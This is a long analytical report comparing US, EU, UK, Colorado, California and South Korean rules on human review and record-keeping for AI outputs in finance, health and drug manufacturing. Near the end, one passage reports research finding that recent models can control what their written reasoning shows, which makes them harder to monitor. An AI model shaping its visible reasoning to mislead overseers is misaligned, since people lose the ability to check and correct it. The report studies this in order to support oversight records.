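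In Rule 17a-4, an audit trail is the history of a stored record. It would show that someone altered a chatbot's answer a month after it was archived, but not whether anyone reviewed the answer before the customer received it. The system must also automatically verify that its processes for storing and retaining records are complete and accurate. This check does little to catch messages that never reach the archive, such as those sent through an app the firm does not monitor.

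Estimates of the time broker-dealers spend preserving records vary widely. SEC staff estimated in the Federal Register (2025) that complying with Rule 17a-4's preservation requirements takes each of about 3,298 broker-dealers an average of 254 hours a year. In SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026), a letter from the industry's main trade association, firms reported between 2,000 hours at the smaller ones and 42,320 at a large one. SIFMA wants lighter rules and based its figures on small, informal surveys. The two estimates may conflict less than they seem to, because many of the 3,298 firms in the SEC's average are tiny.

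Large firms in the survey reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. In its letter, SIFMA put the annual total at more than one trillion, but 28 million each weekday comes to about seven billion a year. Even at the lower figure, people could read only a small fraction of them. About 44% of firms had never permanently deleted messages they had determined they did not need to keep.

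SIFMA proposes requiring firms to keep internal communications only when they are between people, at least one of whom is registered. This would exclude anything a bot generates. Firms would no longer have to keep many routine alerts that no investigator will want, but they could also discard useful evidence. For example, a broker might ask an in-house assistant whether a fund suits a retired customer, then pass on the answer by telephone. If the answer is bad and the firm has deleted the exchange, nobody can establish whether the bad advice came from the model or the broker.

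The SEC may narrow the rule, which covers communications relating to a firm's "business as such". That phrase has been in the rule since 1961, and the SEC has never defined it, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). Sidley also notes that the SEC's regulatory agenda includes a deregulatory proposal on this provision. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that the SEC had scheduled the proposal for October 2026 and might clarify the phrase or remove it.

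### What FINRA suggests for generative AI

Rule 17a-4 probably covers both a customer's question to an assistant and the assistant's answer, since the question is a communication received and the answer is a communication sent. The rule does not mention the model version, prompt template or settings, which BankGPT's investigators needed as much as the conversation.

In the *GenAI* chapter of its 2026 annual oversight report, FINRA suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs to confirm that a tool still works as expected and complies with the rules. This monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, tracking which model version the firm used and when, and having people review outputs, with regular checks for errors and bias.

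According to the chapter, firms that use AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with some independence, may want to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to involve a person, how to track the agent's actions and decisions, and how to limit what it can do. The chapter does not prescribe answers. FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make an outcome hard to trace.

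| Subject | Binding rule | FINRA's suggestion for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Keep business communications for at least three years (Rule 17a-4) | Store prompt and output logs |
| Model version | No express requirement | Track which version the firm used and when |
| Review of correspondence | Record the reviewer, the message, the date and any action on significant issues (Rule 3110) | Have people review outputs and regularly check for errors and bias |
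| Approval of retail communications | A principal approves before use, with exceptions (Rule 2210) | None specific to approval |
| Actions by AI agents | General duty to supervise (Rule 3110) | Consider how to track actions and where to involve a person |

The suggestions are optional, but examiners could still give them some weight. Rule 3110 requires a reasonably designed supervisory system, and a firm that cannot tell which model version answered a customer will find it hard to show that it supervised the model. FINRA found that its members mostly use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, so many outputs never reach a customer directly.

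### The proposal to end compulsory approval

The strictest form of human review in FINRA's rules, now in question, is Rule 2210's requirement that a qualified principal approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. The rule divides written communications with the public into three categories. A retail communication goes to more than 25 retail customers within 30 days, correspondence goes to 25 or fewer, and an institutional communication goes only to institutional investors. The main exceptions to prior approval are posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither make a recommendation nor promote the firm's products or services.

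On 9 July 2026, FINRA proposed in Notice 26-14 to replace this requirement. Each firm would write its own procedures to determine which categories of retail communication need a principal's approval before use. A firm could still require approval for all of them.

FINRA says the line between fixed posts, which a principal must approve, and interactive posts, which need no such approval, has blurred on social media. It says AI-generated text is also hard to classify, because the rule that applies depends on how many people receive the text and whether it recommends or promotes something. If a model writes a paragraph promoting a bond fund, the paragraph is correspondence when it goes to one customer, but a principal must approve it before the firm sends it to 26 retail customers within a month. FINRA adds that the potential speed and volume of AI-generated communications make these difficulties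 worse. Some firms had also told FINRA that compulsory approval by a principal does not fit with extensive use of AI to review communications.

Suppose a firm has a model write 500 versions of a fund advertisement for different groups of customers. If a principal needs six minutes to check each one, approving them all takes 50 hours. Under the proposal, the firm might instead approve the template in advance, have a principal read the versions that mention past returns, and check a sample of the rest after release.

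Firms would consider eight factors when deciding what to approve in advance, and could add others. Four concern the product and the text: the product's complexity and the firm's familiarity with it, whether the product comes from an affiliate or another company, whether the text makes a recommendation or promotes something, and whether it includes performance data, rankings or comparisons. The other four concern people and distribution: the qualifications of whoever prepared the text, past problems with communications from the firm or its staff, whether the text appears tailored to a particular audience or person, and the medium and method of distribution.

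The list includes neither AI authorship nor volume. This is consistent with FINRA's policy of technological neutrality, and a false promise about a fund does the same damage whoever wrote it. But it leaves a gap, because a faulty prompt template can repeat one mistake in thousands of messages that would each look low-risk. FINRA also does not explain whether tailoring makes a text more or less risky. Firms would need to know this because a language model can tailor every message it writes.

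A firm that stopped approving everything would have to train its staff, document the training, and carry out surveillance and follow-up, as it already must for correspondence. It would also have to keep evidence that it had put its procedures in place and followed them, and give FINRA that evidence on request. For many communications, the proof of supervision would be evidence that the whole system worked, rather than an approval of the particular item. An investigator looking into a complaint about one advertisement might find training records and surveillance reports but no evidence that anyone had read the advertisement.

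A principal would still have to approve retail research reports before use, and any communication before the firm files it with FINRA. The content standards would stay the same, so firms would remain liable for misleading text even if nobody had reviewed it.

On the same day as the notice, FINRA filed a separate proposal to stop requiring a principal's approval when an investment adviser is late in dividing a bulk order among its clients. FINRA cited the limited usefulness of such approval "in today's automated environment".

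### What the filing numbers show

Firms must file certain retail communications with FINRA, whose staff check them against the content standards. FINRA's economic assessment covers the required filings from 2023 to 2025.

| Group of filings | Number | Share noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use, by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 69% |
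| Filed before first use, with certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 13% |

The last two rows are subsets of the 4,501 filings made before first use. Noncompliance includes technical breaches as well as serious ones, so these figures are not rates of misleading advertising.

Communications that firms had to file in advance were noncompliant much more often than the others, mostly because of new firms. These firms made 889 of the roughly 1,080 noncompliant filings in that group, and without them the rate falls to about 6%, lower than the rate for communications filed after use. Citing these figures, FINRA would require new firms to file in advance for a full year from their first filing, but would let firms file fund rankings and comparisons up to ten business days after first use.

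The figures are weaker evidence about the effect of ending compulsory approval. A principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a principal should already have approved nearly everything in the table. FINRA's staff nonetheless found fault with about 17,000 of the communications filed after use, so human approval evidently lets many errors through. The data do not show how many errors it stopped, because the table omits drafts that principals rejected or corrected and there is no comparison group without approval. Ending review could triple the error rate for the affected communications if principals catch two faulty drafts for every one they miss, but it would change little if they catch almost none.

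The figures also cover only types of communication that firms must file, and FINRA does not separate those that a model wrote. Over the three years, 593 firms filed an average of 299 communications each, but the median was eight, so a small number of firms supplied most of the total.

FINRA concedes that its proposal may reduce oversight of some communications but does not expect any material loss of investor protection. It relies on the unchanged content standards, firms' continuing liability, training and surveillance. These safeguards are reasonable, but the assessment includes no trial in which firms stopped requiring prior approval for some communications and then counted the errors. A firm could run such a trial by releasing a random half of its low-risk messages without prior approval and having principals check both halves afterwards.

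In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after use, down from 38 in 2023. A firm has up to ten business days to file, so a misleading advertisement could circulate for about five weeks before the regulator responded. FINRA acknowledges that investors may act on false information in fund rankings and comparisons before anyone corrects it.

### Comments on the proposal and later steps

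Two comment letters support the change, but one gives much more detail than the other. Mannello, a senior advertising supervision principal, points to the growing volume of digital and technology-assisted content and wants firms to be able to put review resources where they protect investors most. Mannello does this kind of work but provides no data.

The ICFDT (2026), which issues professional credentials in derivatives trading, agrees with the direction but objects to one of the eight factors, the preparer's qualifications. A firm can tell from a text whether it makes a recommendation, but not how qualified its preparer is. Unless the preparer is registered, the firm may have only that person's own account of their qualifications. The ICFDT predicts that firms will copy this factor into their procedures and never apply it. It considers this worse than leaving the factor out, because the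 procedures would appear to cover something they don't.

The objection is even stronger for AI-generated text, because a model, a prompt, a template and a checking step all contribute to it. The ICFDT wants the factor to apply to the person who carried out or supervised the check, and wants firms to record that person's name. FINRA's notice partly meets this request by allowing firms to consider the qualifications of those who supervise, validate or review an AI tool, but it does not require them to record a name for each communication.

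The ICFDT discloses that it would benefit from any rule that gave weight to credentials. Its proposal for a named checker does not depend on that interest, and it would help an investigator. However, if the named person validated the tool in January and the tool wrote a bad advertisement in June, the investigator would learn from the name who vouched for the tool, but not who, if anyone, read the advertisement.

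The notice also does not specify what evidence a firm needs when another model does the reviewing. The firm would need to know which version of the reviewing model made each decision. As with any escalation rule, it would also need people to check some of the messages that the model marked safe.

Comments closed on 11 September 2026. A request for comment does not change any rule. To do that, FINRA has to file a formal proposal with the SEC, which then decides whether to approve it. The SEC approved changes to Rule 2210 that autumn, but they came from a separate proposal and did not end compulsory approval. Almazora (2026) reported in *Hybrid RIAs to get a head start on FINRA performance projections rule* that those changes let broker-dealers share targeted returns with investors.

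### What applies to banks

Banking supervisors would oversee BankGPT itself. In April 2026, the three main US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) describes a risk-based approach suited to each bank's size, complexity and use of models. The Federal Reserve expects it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

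The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the new guidance, SR 26-2. The guidance covers a statistical formula that a bank uses to predict which borrowers will default, but not a language model that advises the same borrowers. This is surprising if one considers only risk, since the formula is much easier to test. One defence of the exclusion is that the methods for validating a formula, such as comparing its predictions with later defaults, do not transfer easily to a system that writes free text.

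The law still applies to these systems even though the guidance leaves them out. Banks must meet general safety and soundness standards, which require internal controls suited to their size and activities. The agencies' 2023 guidance on outside suppliers is relevant when a bank buys its model from another company. Fair lending law requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, even if a model produced the decision. But none of these texts lists what a bank must record when a person reviews a model's output. A US broker-dealer therefore has a clearer duty to record who reviewed an email about a bond fund than a US bank has to record who reviewed a model's mortgage advice.

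The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) has addressed generative AI directly. Its opt-out gives bank customers some power to start a human review, whereas FINRA's rules mostly let the firm choose what to review. If a bank logs these requests, it also learns which answers its customers distrusted, including some that its filters passed. The opt-out helps little, though, if far more customers ask for a person than the available staff can handle.

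### Accountability without review of every output

Some officials doubt that the right safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a person who takes part in the process before it finishes. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

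In large deployments where reviewers would have only seconds to check each answer, making a senior manager responsible for the whole assistant may do more good than requiring reviewers to approve every answer. Unlike the reviewers, the manager can change the model, hire more reviewers or withdraw the assistant. A manager who expects to be held responsible for failures also has a reason to look for them.

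Holding a manager accountable does not by itself reveal errors, however. A manager who is not told about wrong answers cannot act on them, and a penalty two years later does not help the customer who took out an unsuitable mortgage. The manager would still need people to read some of the outputs, and a regulator would need records to tell whether the manager had been careless or had taken every reasonable precaution.

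## What health, medicines and automated-decision rules require

FINRA's rule on correspondence requires a qualified person to review messages and the firm to keep proof of the review. Rules on health care, drug manufacturing and automated decisions often impose only one of these duties. In California, a health insurer may refuse treatment on medical grounds only if a clinician makes the decision, but the state requires little proof that the clinician read the file. US health privacy law requires hospitals to log activity in their computer systems, but not to have anyone review what a language model writes.

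### Activity logs in US health care

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects patients' data in the US. Its Security Rule binds health plans, most hospitals and doctors, and the contractors that handle patient data for them. These organisations must have mechanisms to record and examine activity in any system that contains or uses electronic health information about identifiable patients. As the guide *HIPAA Audit Controls Standard (45 CFR 164.312(b))* notes, the rule does not specify which events to log.

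Suppose a hospital's language model reads a patient's chart and drafts a discharge summary, and a doctor corrects the dose of a blood thinner before signing it. The hospital's log would normally show that the model's account read the chart and that the doctor opened and signed the summary. But the audit standard does not require the hospital to keep the model's draft, so the log may not show that the dose was wrong or that the doctor corrected it.

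This gap makes sense given what the logs are for. In a newsletter on audit controls, the US health department (HHS, 2017) warned that hackers or malicious insiders can hide what they did if an organisation fails to protect its logs. A log meant to catch an employee snooping in a neighbour's chart has to show who opened the chart, but not whether a doctor used any judgement.

The HIPAA Security Rule requires organisations to keep policies and other required documentation for six years, but it does not clearly apply that period to audit logs. HHS proposed a stricter rule in January 2025, and Epstein Becker Green's *HIPAA Security Rule Redline* (2025) shows the proposed changes against the existing text. The existing one-sentence standard on audit controls was still in force in May 2026.

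### Denials of care that only a clinician may make

Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in effect since January 2025, applies when insurers or their contractors use AI or other software in these decisions. According to the bill's Senate sponsor, a licensed physician, or another health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make any decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

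The clinician must consider the individual patient. According to Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, the software must also rely on the patient's medical history and circumstances rather than on generalised datasets. An insurer could not refuse a tenth week of physiotherapy just because most patients with the same injury recover in nine.

The law restricts refusals much more than approvals, so an insurer can let software approve routine requests and send the rest to clinicians. If an insurer receives 10,000 requests a day and its software approves 9,000, clinicians must decide the other 1,000. At 12 minutes each, that takes 200 hours, or 25 clinicians working eight-hour days. An insurer short of clinicians cannot have the software postpone care on medical grounds, because the law treats such a delay like a refusal. It can approve more requests,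 hire more clinicians or have its clinicians spend less time on each request.

SB 1120 does little to prevent rushed reviews. Older provisions of California's insurance law require insurers to explain the clinical reasons in a refusal letter and to give the doctor who requested the treatment the name of the professional responsible. An investigator therefore has a name and a reason for each refusal, but a model can draft the reason and a clinician can sign it without opening the patient's file. SB 1120 does not require a record of which documents the clinician read or for how long, nor does it set a retention period for such a record.

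The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) gives health insurers guidance on SB 1120, which lets regulators inspect insurers' utilization management software. An inspector could compare the software's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions and look for automation bias if the two almost always agreed.

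### Software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as a device, so its maker may need the agency's clearance before selling it. A 2016 law excludes certain software that helps health professionals make decisions from device regulation. As Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains, one condition is that the software is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software to diagnose or treat a patient.

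A program that recommends an antibiotic may qualify for the exclusion if it shows the relevant guideline, the patient's allergy record and the lab results it used, because a doctor can check these and disagree. A program that gives only the drug's name would have difficulty qualifying. A language model can write a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer, so a doctor needs the underlying evidence as well as the model's explanation.

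*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the FDA's current position. The FDA issued this final guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. The law firm Covington (2026) reports that the FDA now considers urgency as part of the independent-review condition. If software is intended for time-critical decisions, the professional may be unable to review its reasoning independently. The FDA did not define "time-critical", so a company selling a sepsis alert for emergency departments cannot be sure how much time a doctor must have to review it.

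This condition concerns what the software allows a doctor to do. It does not require the doctor to check anything or the hospital to record a check. Software can therefore qualify for the exclusion even if many of its users, like Skitka's students, follow its advice when the evidence in front of them contradicts it. The exclusion covers only software for health professionals, and Covington notes that the new guidance does not address tools for patients.

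### Signed records in drug manufacturing

Drug manufacturing has some of the strictest rules on proving who did what. In the US, the FDA's regulation 21 CFR Part 11, in force since 1997, applies when a company keeps electronic versions of records that other FDA rules require, such as the production history of a batch of tablets. The company must use secure, time-stamped, computer-generated audit trails that record when operators create, change or delete these records. Changes must not obscure earlier entries.

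Part 11 also requires an electronically signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. This helps an investigator tell whether a manager wrote a report or only approved it. HIPAA's audit standard does not require that distinction.

The FDA's manufacturing rules require a company's quality control unit to approve or reject each batch of medicine. Part 11, a separate set of rules, governs the electronic record of that decision but does not itself require a human to make any decision. A company must keep the audit trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, which for a batch record usually means at least a year after the medicine's expiry date.

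Suppose a language model drafts a report on why a batch failed a test and blames operator error. The quality manager changes the cause to a faulty sensor and signs as approver. If the company saved the draft in its records system, the audit trail will show the original cause, the correction, and who made it and when. If the manager edited the draft in a chat window and pasted only the final version into the system, the audit trail will not show the correction.

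Part 11 refers to operators' actions because it was written with people in mind. If an AI agent edits records through an employee's login, the audit trail will show the agent's changes as the employee's. A company can avoid this by giving the agent its own account.

### Language models under the EU's draft manufacturing rules

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the standard that medicine makers must follow, covers computer systems in Annex 11, whose current version dates from 2011. Under it, companies should consider, based on risk, keeping an audit trail of relevant changes and deletions, and should document the reason for each. If a company uses a computer system to release batches, only a Qualified Person, the specialist responsible for release under EU law, may certify them, and the system must record who did.

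In its July 2025 *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, the European Commission sought comments on a revised Annex 11, a new Annex 22 on AI and a revised chapter on documentation. According to GMP Insiders' *2025 EU GMP Draft Updates*, the new Annex 11 would extend to cloud services, AI and outside technology suppliers, whereas the 2011 version focused on validation and access control.

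The draft Annex 22 goes further than the other rules described here by barring language models from some work. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the draft stated that generative AI and language models should not be used in critical manufacturing applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For example, a model could not decide whether a batch passes a purity test, but it could draft training material if a qualified person took responsibility for checking that the text was suitable.

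The draft would also require a company that tests a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision to keep records of that process and possibly review every output. The company would also have to monitor the operator's training and performance, as it would for any other manual task. This provision treats the operator as a part of the process that can fail and needs testing, which most of the other rules do not. It is for simpler models that always give the same output for the same input. For language models in less critical work, companies may consider the draft's principles where they apply.

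According to the most recent accounts, neither revised annex is final. Many respondents to the consultation supported allowing generative AI, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) scheduled a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 while it reassessed the exclusion. GMP Publishing reported that the drafters had finished reviewing comments on Annex 22 but still had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to examine in detail. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) reports that no adopted text had replaced the draft as of August 2026. Manufacturers should therefore neither treat the ban on language models as current law nor assume that it will be dropped.

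### A review on request in Colorado

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, noted that a pending court challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date.

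The law covers software that processes personal data and has more than a trivial effect on decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. A credit-rating model is still covered when a loan officer makes the final decision, as long as the rating influences the outcome. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a decision with genuine human involvement is not solely automated.

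If the decision goes against a consumer, they can ask for a "meaningful human review", which the company must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, and must understand the software's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind its output. They must consider the relevant evidence available and not "default to the system output". The law does not require anyone to check a refusal before it takes effect.

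Review on request needs far fewer people than universal review. If a lender refuses 2,000 applications a month and 5% of those applicants request a review that takes an hour, the reviews take 100 hours a month. Checking all 2,000 refusals in advance would take 2,000 hours. However, review on request covers only the cases where someone knows how to complain and thinks it is worth the effort.

The law has several large exceptions. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. Most organisations under HIPAA are exempt except when they hire or manage staff. A hospital could therefore use a model to prioritise patients without offering this review, but would have to offer it to a nurse it rejected for a job with a model's help. The law also does not apply to medical devices that the FDA oversees.

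BankGPT would probably be exempt from Colorado's law if it only answered questions, the bank did not intend or configure it for use in lending decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibited such use. The law also exempts software that only summarises information for a person, provided it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. A loan summary that leaves out a decisive fact is already hard to classify under the GDPR, and this exemption means it might fall outside Colorado's law too.

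### What Colorado's draft rules would put on record

The law requires companies to keep, for at least three years after the decision, records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance. It gives software versions, change logs and documentation of risk-reduction measures as examples, but does not mention the name of a reviewer or the reason for an override.

Draft rules from the state's justice department fill this gap. Under the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), published in August, a company would have to record:

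- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the consumer supplied
- the reviewer's access to information about the software's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output
- a written justification for that choice

This is much more than FINRA requires for a routine email. A Colorado reviewer would have to justify an approval as well as an override, which makes it harder to approve everything by reflex. But the company would record only the evidence "available" to the reviewer, so an investigator could learn that a bank statement was in the file but not whether the reviewer opened it.

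The draft also sets standards for the review. Whenever feasible, the reviewer must be independent and not a subordinate of the original decision-maker. The company must answer within 45 days with reasons specific to the evidence, and where possible it must suspend the decision during the review. Automated decision-making technology "may not assist" in the review, so a reviewer could not ask a second model whether the refusal was right. The reviewer could apparently still use a model to summarise the file, because the law's definition of that technology excludes tools that only summarise.

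In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without examining the underlying evidence. That review is hard to reconcile with the law's requirement to consider relevant primary evidence. The department could reply that reading the evidence would not raise the score above a fixed threshold, but the customer may be challenging the threshold or the accuracy of the score, and checking that the software ran correctly resolves neither complaint.

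Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, the draft makes reviewer capacity legally relevant. Whether a review is commercially reasonable depends partly on the company's size and capacity, the cost of the review and the availability of qualified reviewers. A company with too few reviewers could therefore argue that it owes fewer reviews, which would reward understaffing. The draft limits this by requiring the company to prove its case with specific evidence. It also presumes that a review is reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing.

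These requirements could still change. The department issued a revised draft on 6 October and had not finalised the rules by a public hearing on 26 October, although the law requires it to adopt rules by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months after publication before the duties begin. The department had offered to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the department later. Companies have reason to complain about having to build a review process in weeks while the specification is still changing.

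Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 a company will usually get 60 days to correct a violation before enforcement begins. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little added staff, the state will probably examine few review records unless consumers complain.

### Human involvement as an exit in California

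California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027, but a company can avoid them by involving people in its decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, issued the rules. According to its *FSOR Appendix B*, they cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making when a business makes a significant decision about someone, such as whether to hire them.

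The National Law Review sets out the test of human involvement. A person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. If a person meets all three conditions, the technology falls outside the rules.

Suppose an employer receives 3,000 applications and a model ranks them. A recruiter reads the top 50 carefully and rejects the rest unread. The recruiter may satisfy the test for those 50 people, but nobody analysed the other 2,950 applications, so the model effectively made those decisions. If the recruiter instead spent five seconds on each application, the employer could claim that a person had looked at them all, but it would struggle to show that the recruiter had analysed any of them.

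A business covered by the rules must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request, and generally let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. California's privacy regulations require businesses to keep records of consumers' requests, and of how the business responded, for at least 24 months.

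The rules do not expressly require a record of each human decision that exempts a company from them. If the agency challenged a business that claims exemption because of its recruiters' role, the business would need evidence, and a log of the rankings recruiters changed and why would be far more convincing than a policy document. But if the agency never challenges it, the business can avoid both the duties and the paperwork. Colorado's approach is better here because token human involvement does not exempt a company from the law.

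Many uses fall outside California's rules for other reasons. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the underlying privacy law limits which businesses and systems the rules apply to. For example, it excludes much of the customer data that federal financial privacy law covers, so a bank may have to follow the rules when it ranks job applicants but not when it assesses mortgage applications.

### Safeguards in the UK and South Korea

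On 5 February 2026, the UK relaxed its version of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health information, remain more restricted.

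If a UK bank lets a model refuse a loan, it must tell the applicant about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards, in the Act's part on *Data protection and privacy*, do not specifically require a record of the human intervention or set a retention period. But the bank must be able to demonstrate that it complied, as under the EU's GDPR, so it has good reason to keep a record.

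UK ministers can also specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could, for example, rule out a review in which a person approves a refusal without seeing the application. A detailed definition would make compliance easier to check, but it could encourage companies to do only the minimum. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on automated decisions on 31 March 2026.

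South Korea regulates how companies organise oversight. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The strictest general duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The law firm Shin & Kim gives recruitment and loan screening as examples. The Act applies to companies that develop AI and those that use another company's AI to provide products or services.

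These companies must have a mechanism for human intervention and supervision, as Cooley (2026) explains. According to Baker Botts, another law firm, they must define when and how people can intervene, provide ways to interrupt the system and reverse its actions, train staff, and name a responsible manager. They must keep documents on these arrangements for five years by default.

The Korean rules therefore require proof that a company has a way to intervene, but not a record of each intervention. A lender could produce five years of training material, a named manager and a diagram of its stop button, yet have no evidence that anyone had questioned any of the model's loan refusals. That lender would still be better prepared than one that had never decided who could stop the model.

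### The main frameworks compared

The third column of the table covers only express requirements, not records that an organisation may need in order to show that it complied.

| Framework | Who is bound | Must interventions be recorded? | Retention | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Expressly only for remote biometric identification | Logs: at least six months | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
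| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations making solely automated significant decisions | No | No fixed period | In force |
| FINRA Rule 3110 and SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Yes, for reviewed correspondence | Communications and approvals: at least three years | In force |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | US banks, but not for generative AI | No | None for generative AI | April 2026 |
| HIPAA audit controls | US health plans, providers and their contractors | No, only system activity | No clear period for logs | In force |
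| California SB 1120 | Health insurers and their contractors | Name and reasons for each refusal, under older provisions | None in SB 1120 | January 2025 |
| FDA decision-support guidance | Makers of software for health professionals | No | None | January 2026 |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Companies keeping FDA-required records electronically | Yes, when a person creates, changes, deletes or signs a record | As long as the underlying record | In force |
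| EU GMP Annex 11 (2011) | Medicine manufacturers | Batch certification; other changes according to risk | Follows the underlying record | In force; revision not final |
| EU GMP Annex 22 (draft) | Medicine manufacturers using AI | Yes, where human review replaces some testing | Not settled | None; still a draft in August 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Companies whose software influences major decisions | Not in the law; yes in the August draft rules | Three years after the decision | 1 January 2027 |
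| California automated-decision rules | Businesses under the state's privacy law | No | Consumer requests and responses: 24 months | 1 January 2027 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Organisations making solely automated significant decisions | No | No fixed period | 5 February 2026 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Companies providing high-impact AI | No, only oversight arrangements | Five years by default | 22 January 2026 |

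## What a record of a human intervention must contain

Most of the rules above leave each organisation to decide what to write down when a person approves, edits or stops a model's output. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how a model produced a particular output. Researchers and engineers have proposed several designs, most of them in 2026, and these overlap a good deal. The reason for including each field is easiest to see from the questions an investigator asks after something has gone wrong.

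| Investigator's question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| Which system produced this? | Exact versions of the model, prompt template and settings |
| What did the model work from, and what did it write? | The input, any documents it retrieved, and the unedited output |
| What could the reviewer see? | The material on the reviewer's screen and anything they opened |
| Who reviewed it, and were they entitled to? | The reviewer's identity, role and authority at that moment |
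| Did the reviewer have time to intervene? | When the output appeared and when the reviewer decided |
| What did the reviewer decide, and why? | The decision, the text before and after any edit, and the reason |
| What happened next? | What took effect, and when |

### Why each field is needed

Many organisations would struggle to say which model version produced a given result. According to Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, companies often log what goes into an AI service and what comes out, but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or settings behind a particular result. Recording the product's name is not enough, because the provider can replace the model behind it. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, had this problem when it repeated an experiment about five months later, using a general model name that was not tied to one version.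 Differences between the runs could have come from the settings or from changes over time, and the study could not separate the two.

Retrieved documents change too, so the record must identify the version that the model used. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes an invented warranty claim for an air-conditioning unit. A model generates an argument that a temperature sensor has failed, citing a service bulletin by title. The human reviewer rejects the argument because the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this unit's number ends in 2407. The record keeps the bulletin's version, the rejected argument and the reviewer's reason, so an engineer can check months later whether the reviewer was right. The engineer could not do this if the reviewer had written only "not convincing".

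An organisation can also save the model's written reasoning, but this may not show how the model actually reached its output. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that recent models can solve harder problems than earlier ones without writing out their steps, and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when told to.

A reviewer can judge the same output differently depending on what comes with it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this with five language models as reviewers, analysing 4,551 judgments on 19 compliance tasks. The models caught nearly all the errors, because the evidence against a wrong answer was always visible. But some rejected more correct outputs when these came with a more elaborate account of the steps behind them. People may react differently, but the result is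 a reason to save what the reviewer saw as well as what the model wrote.

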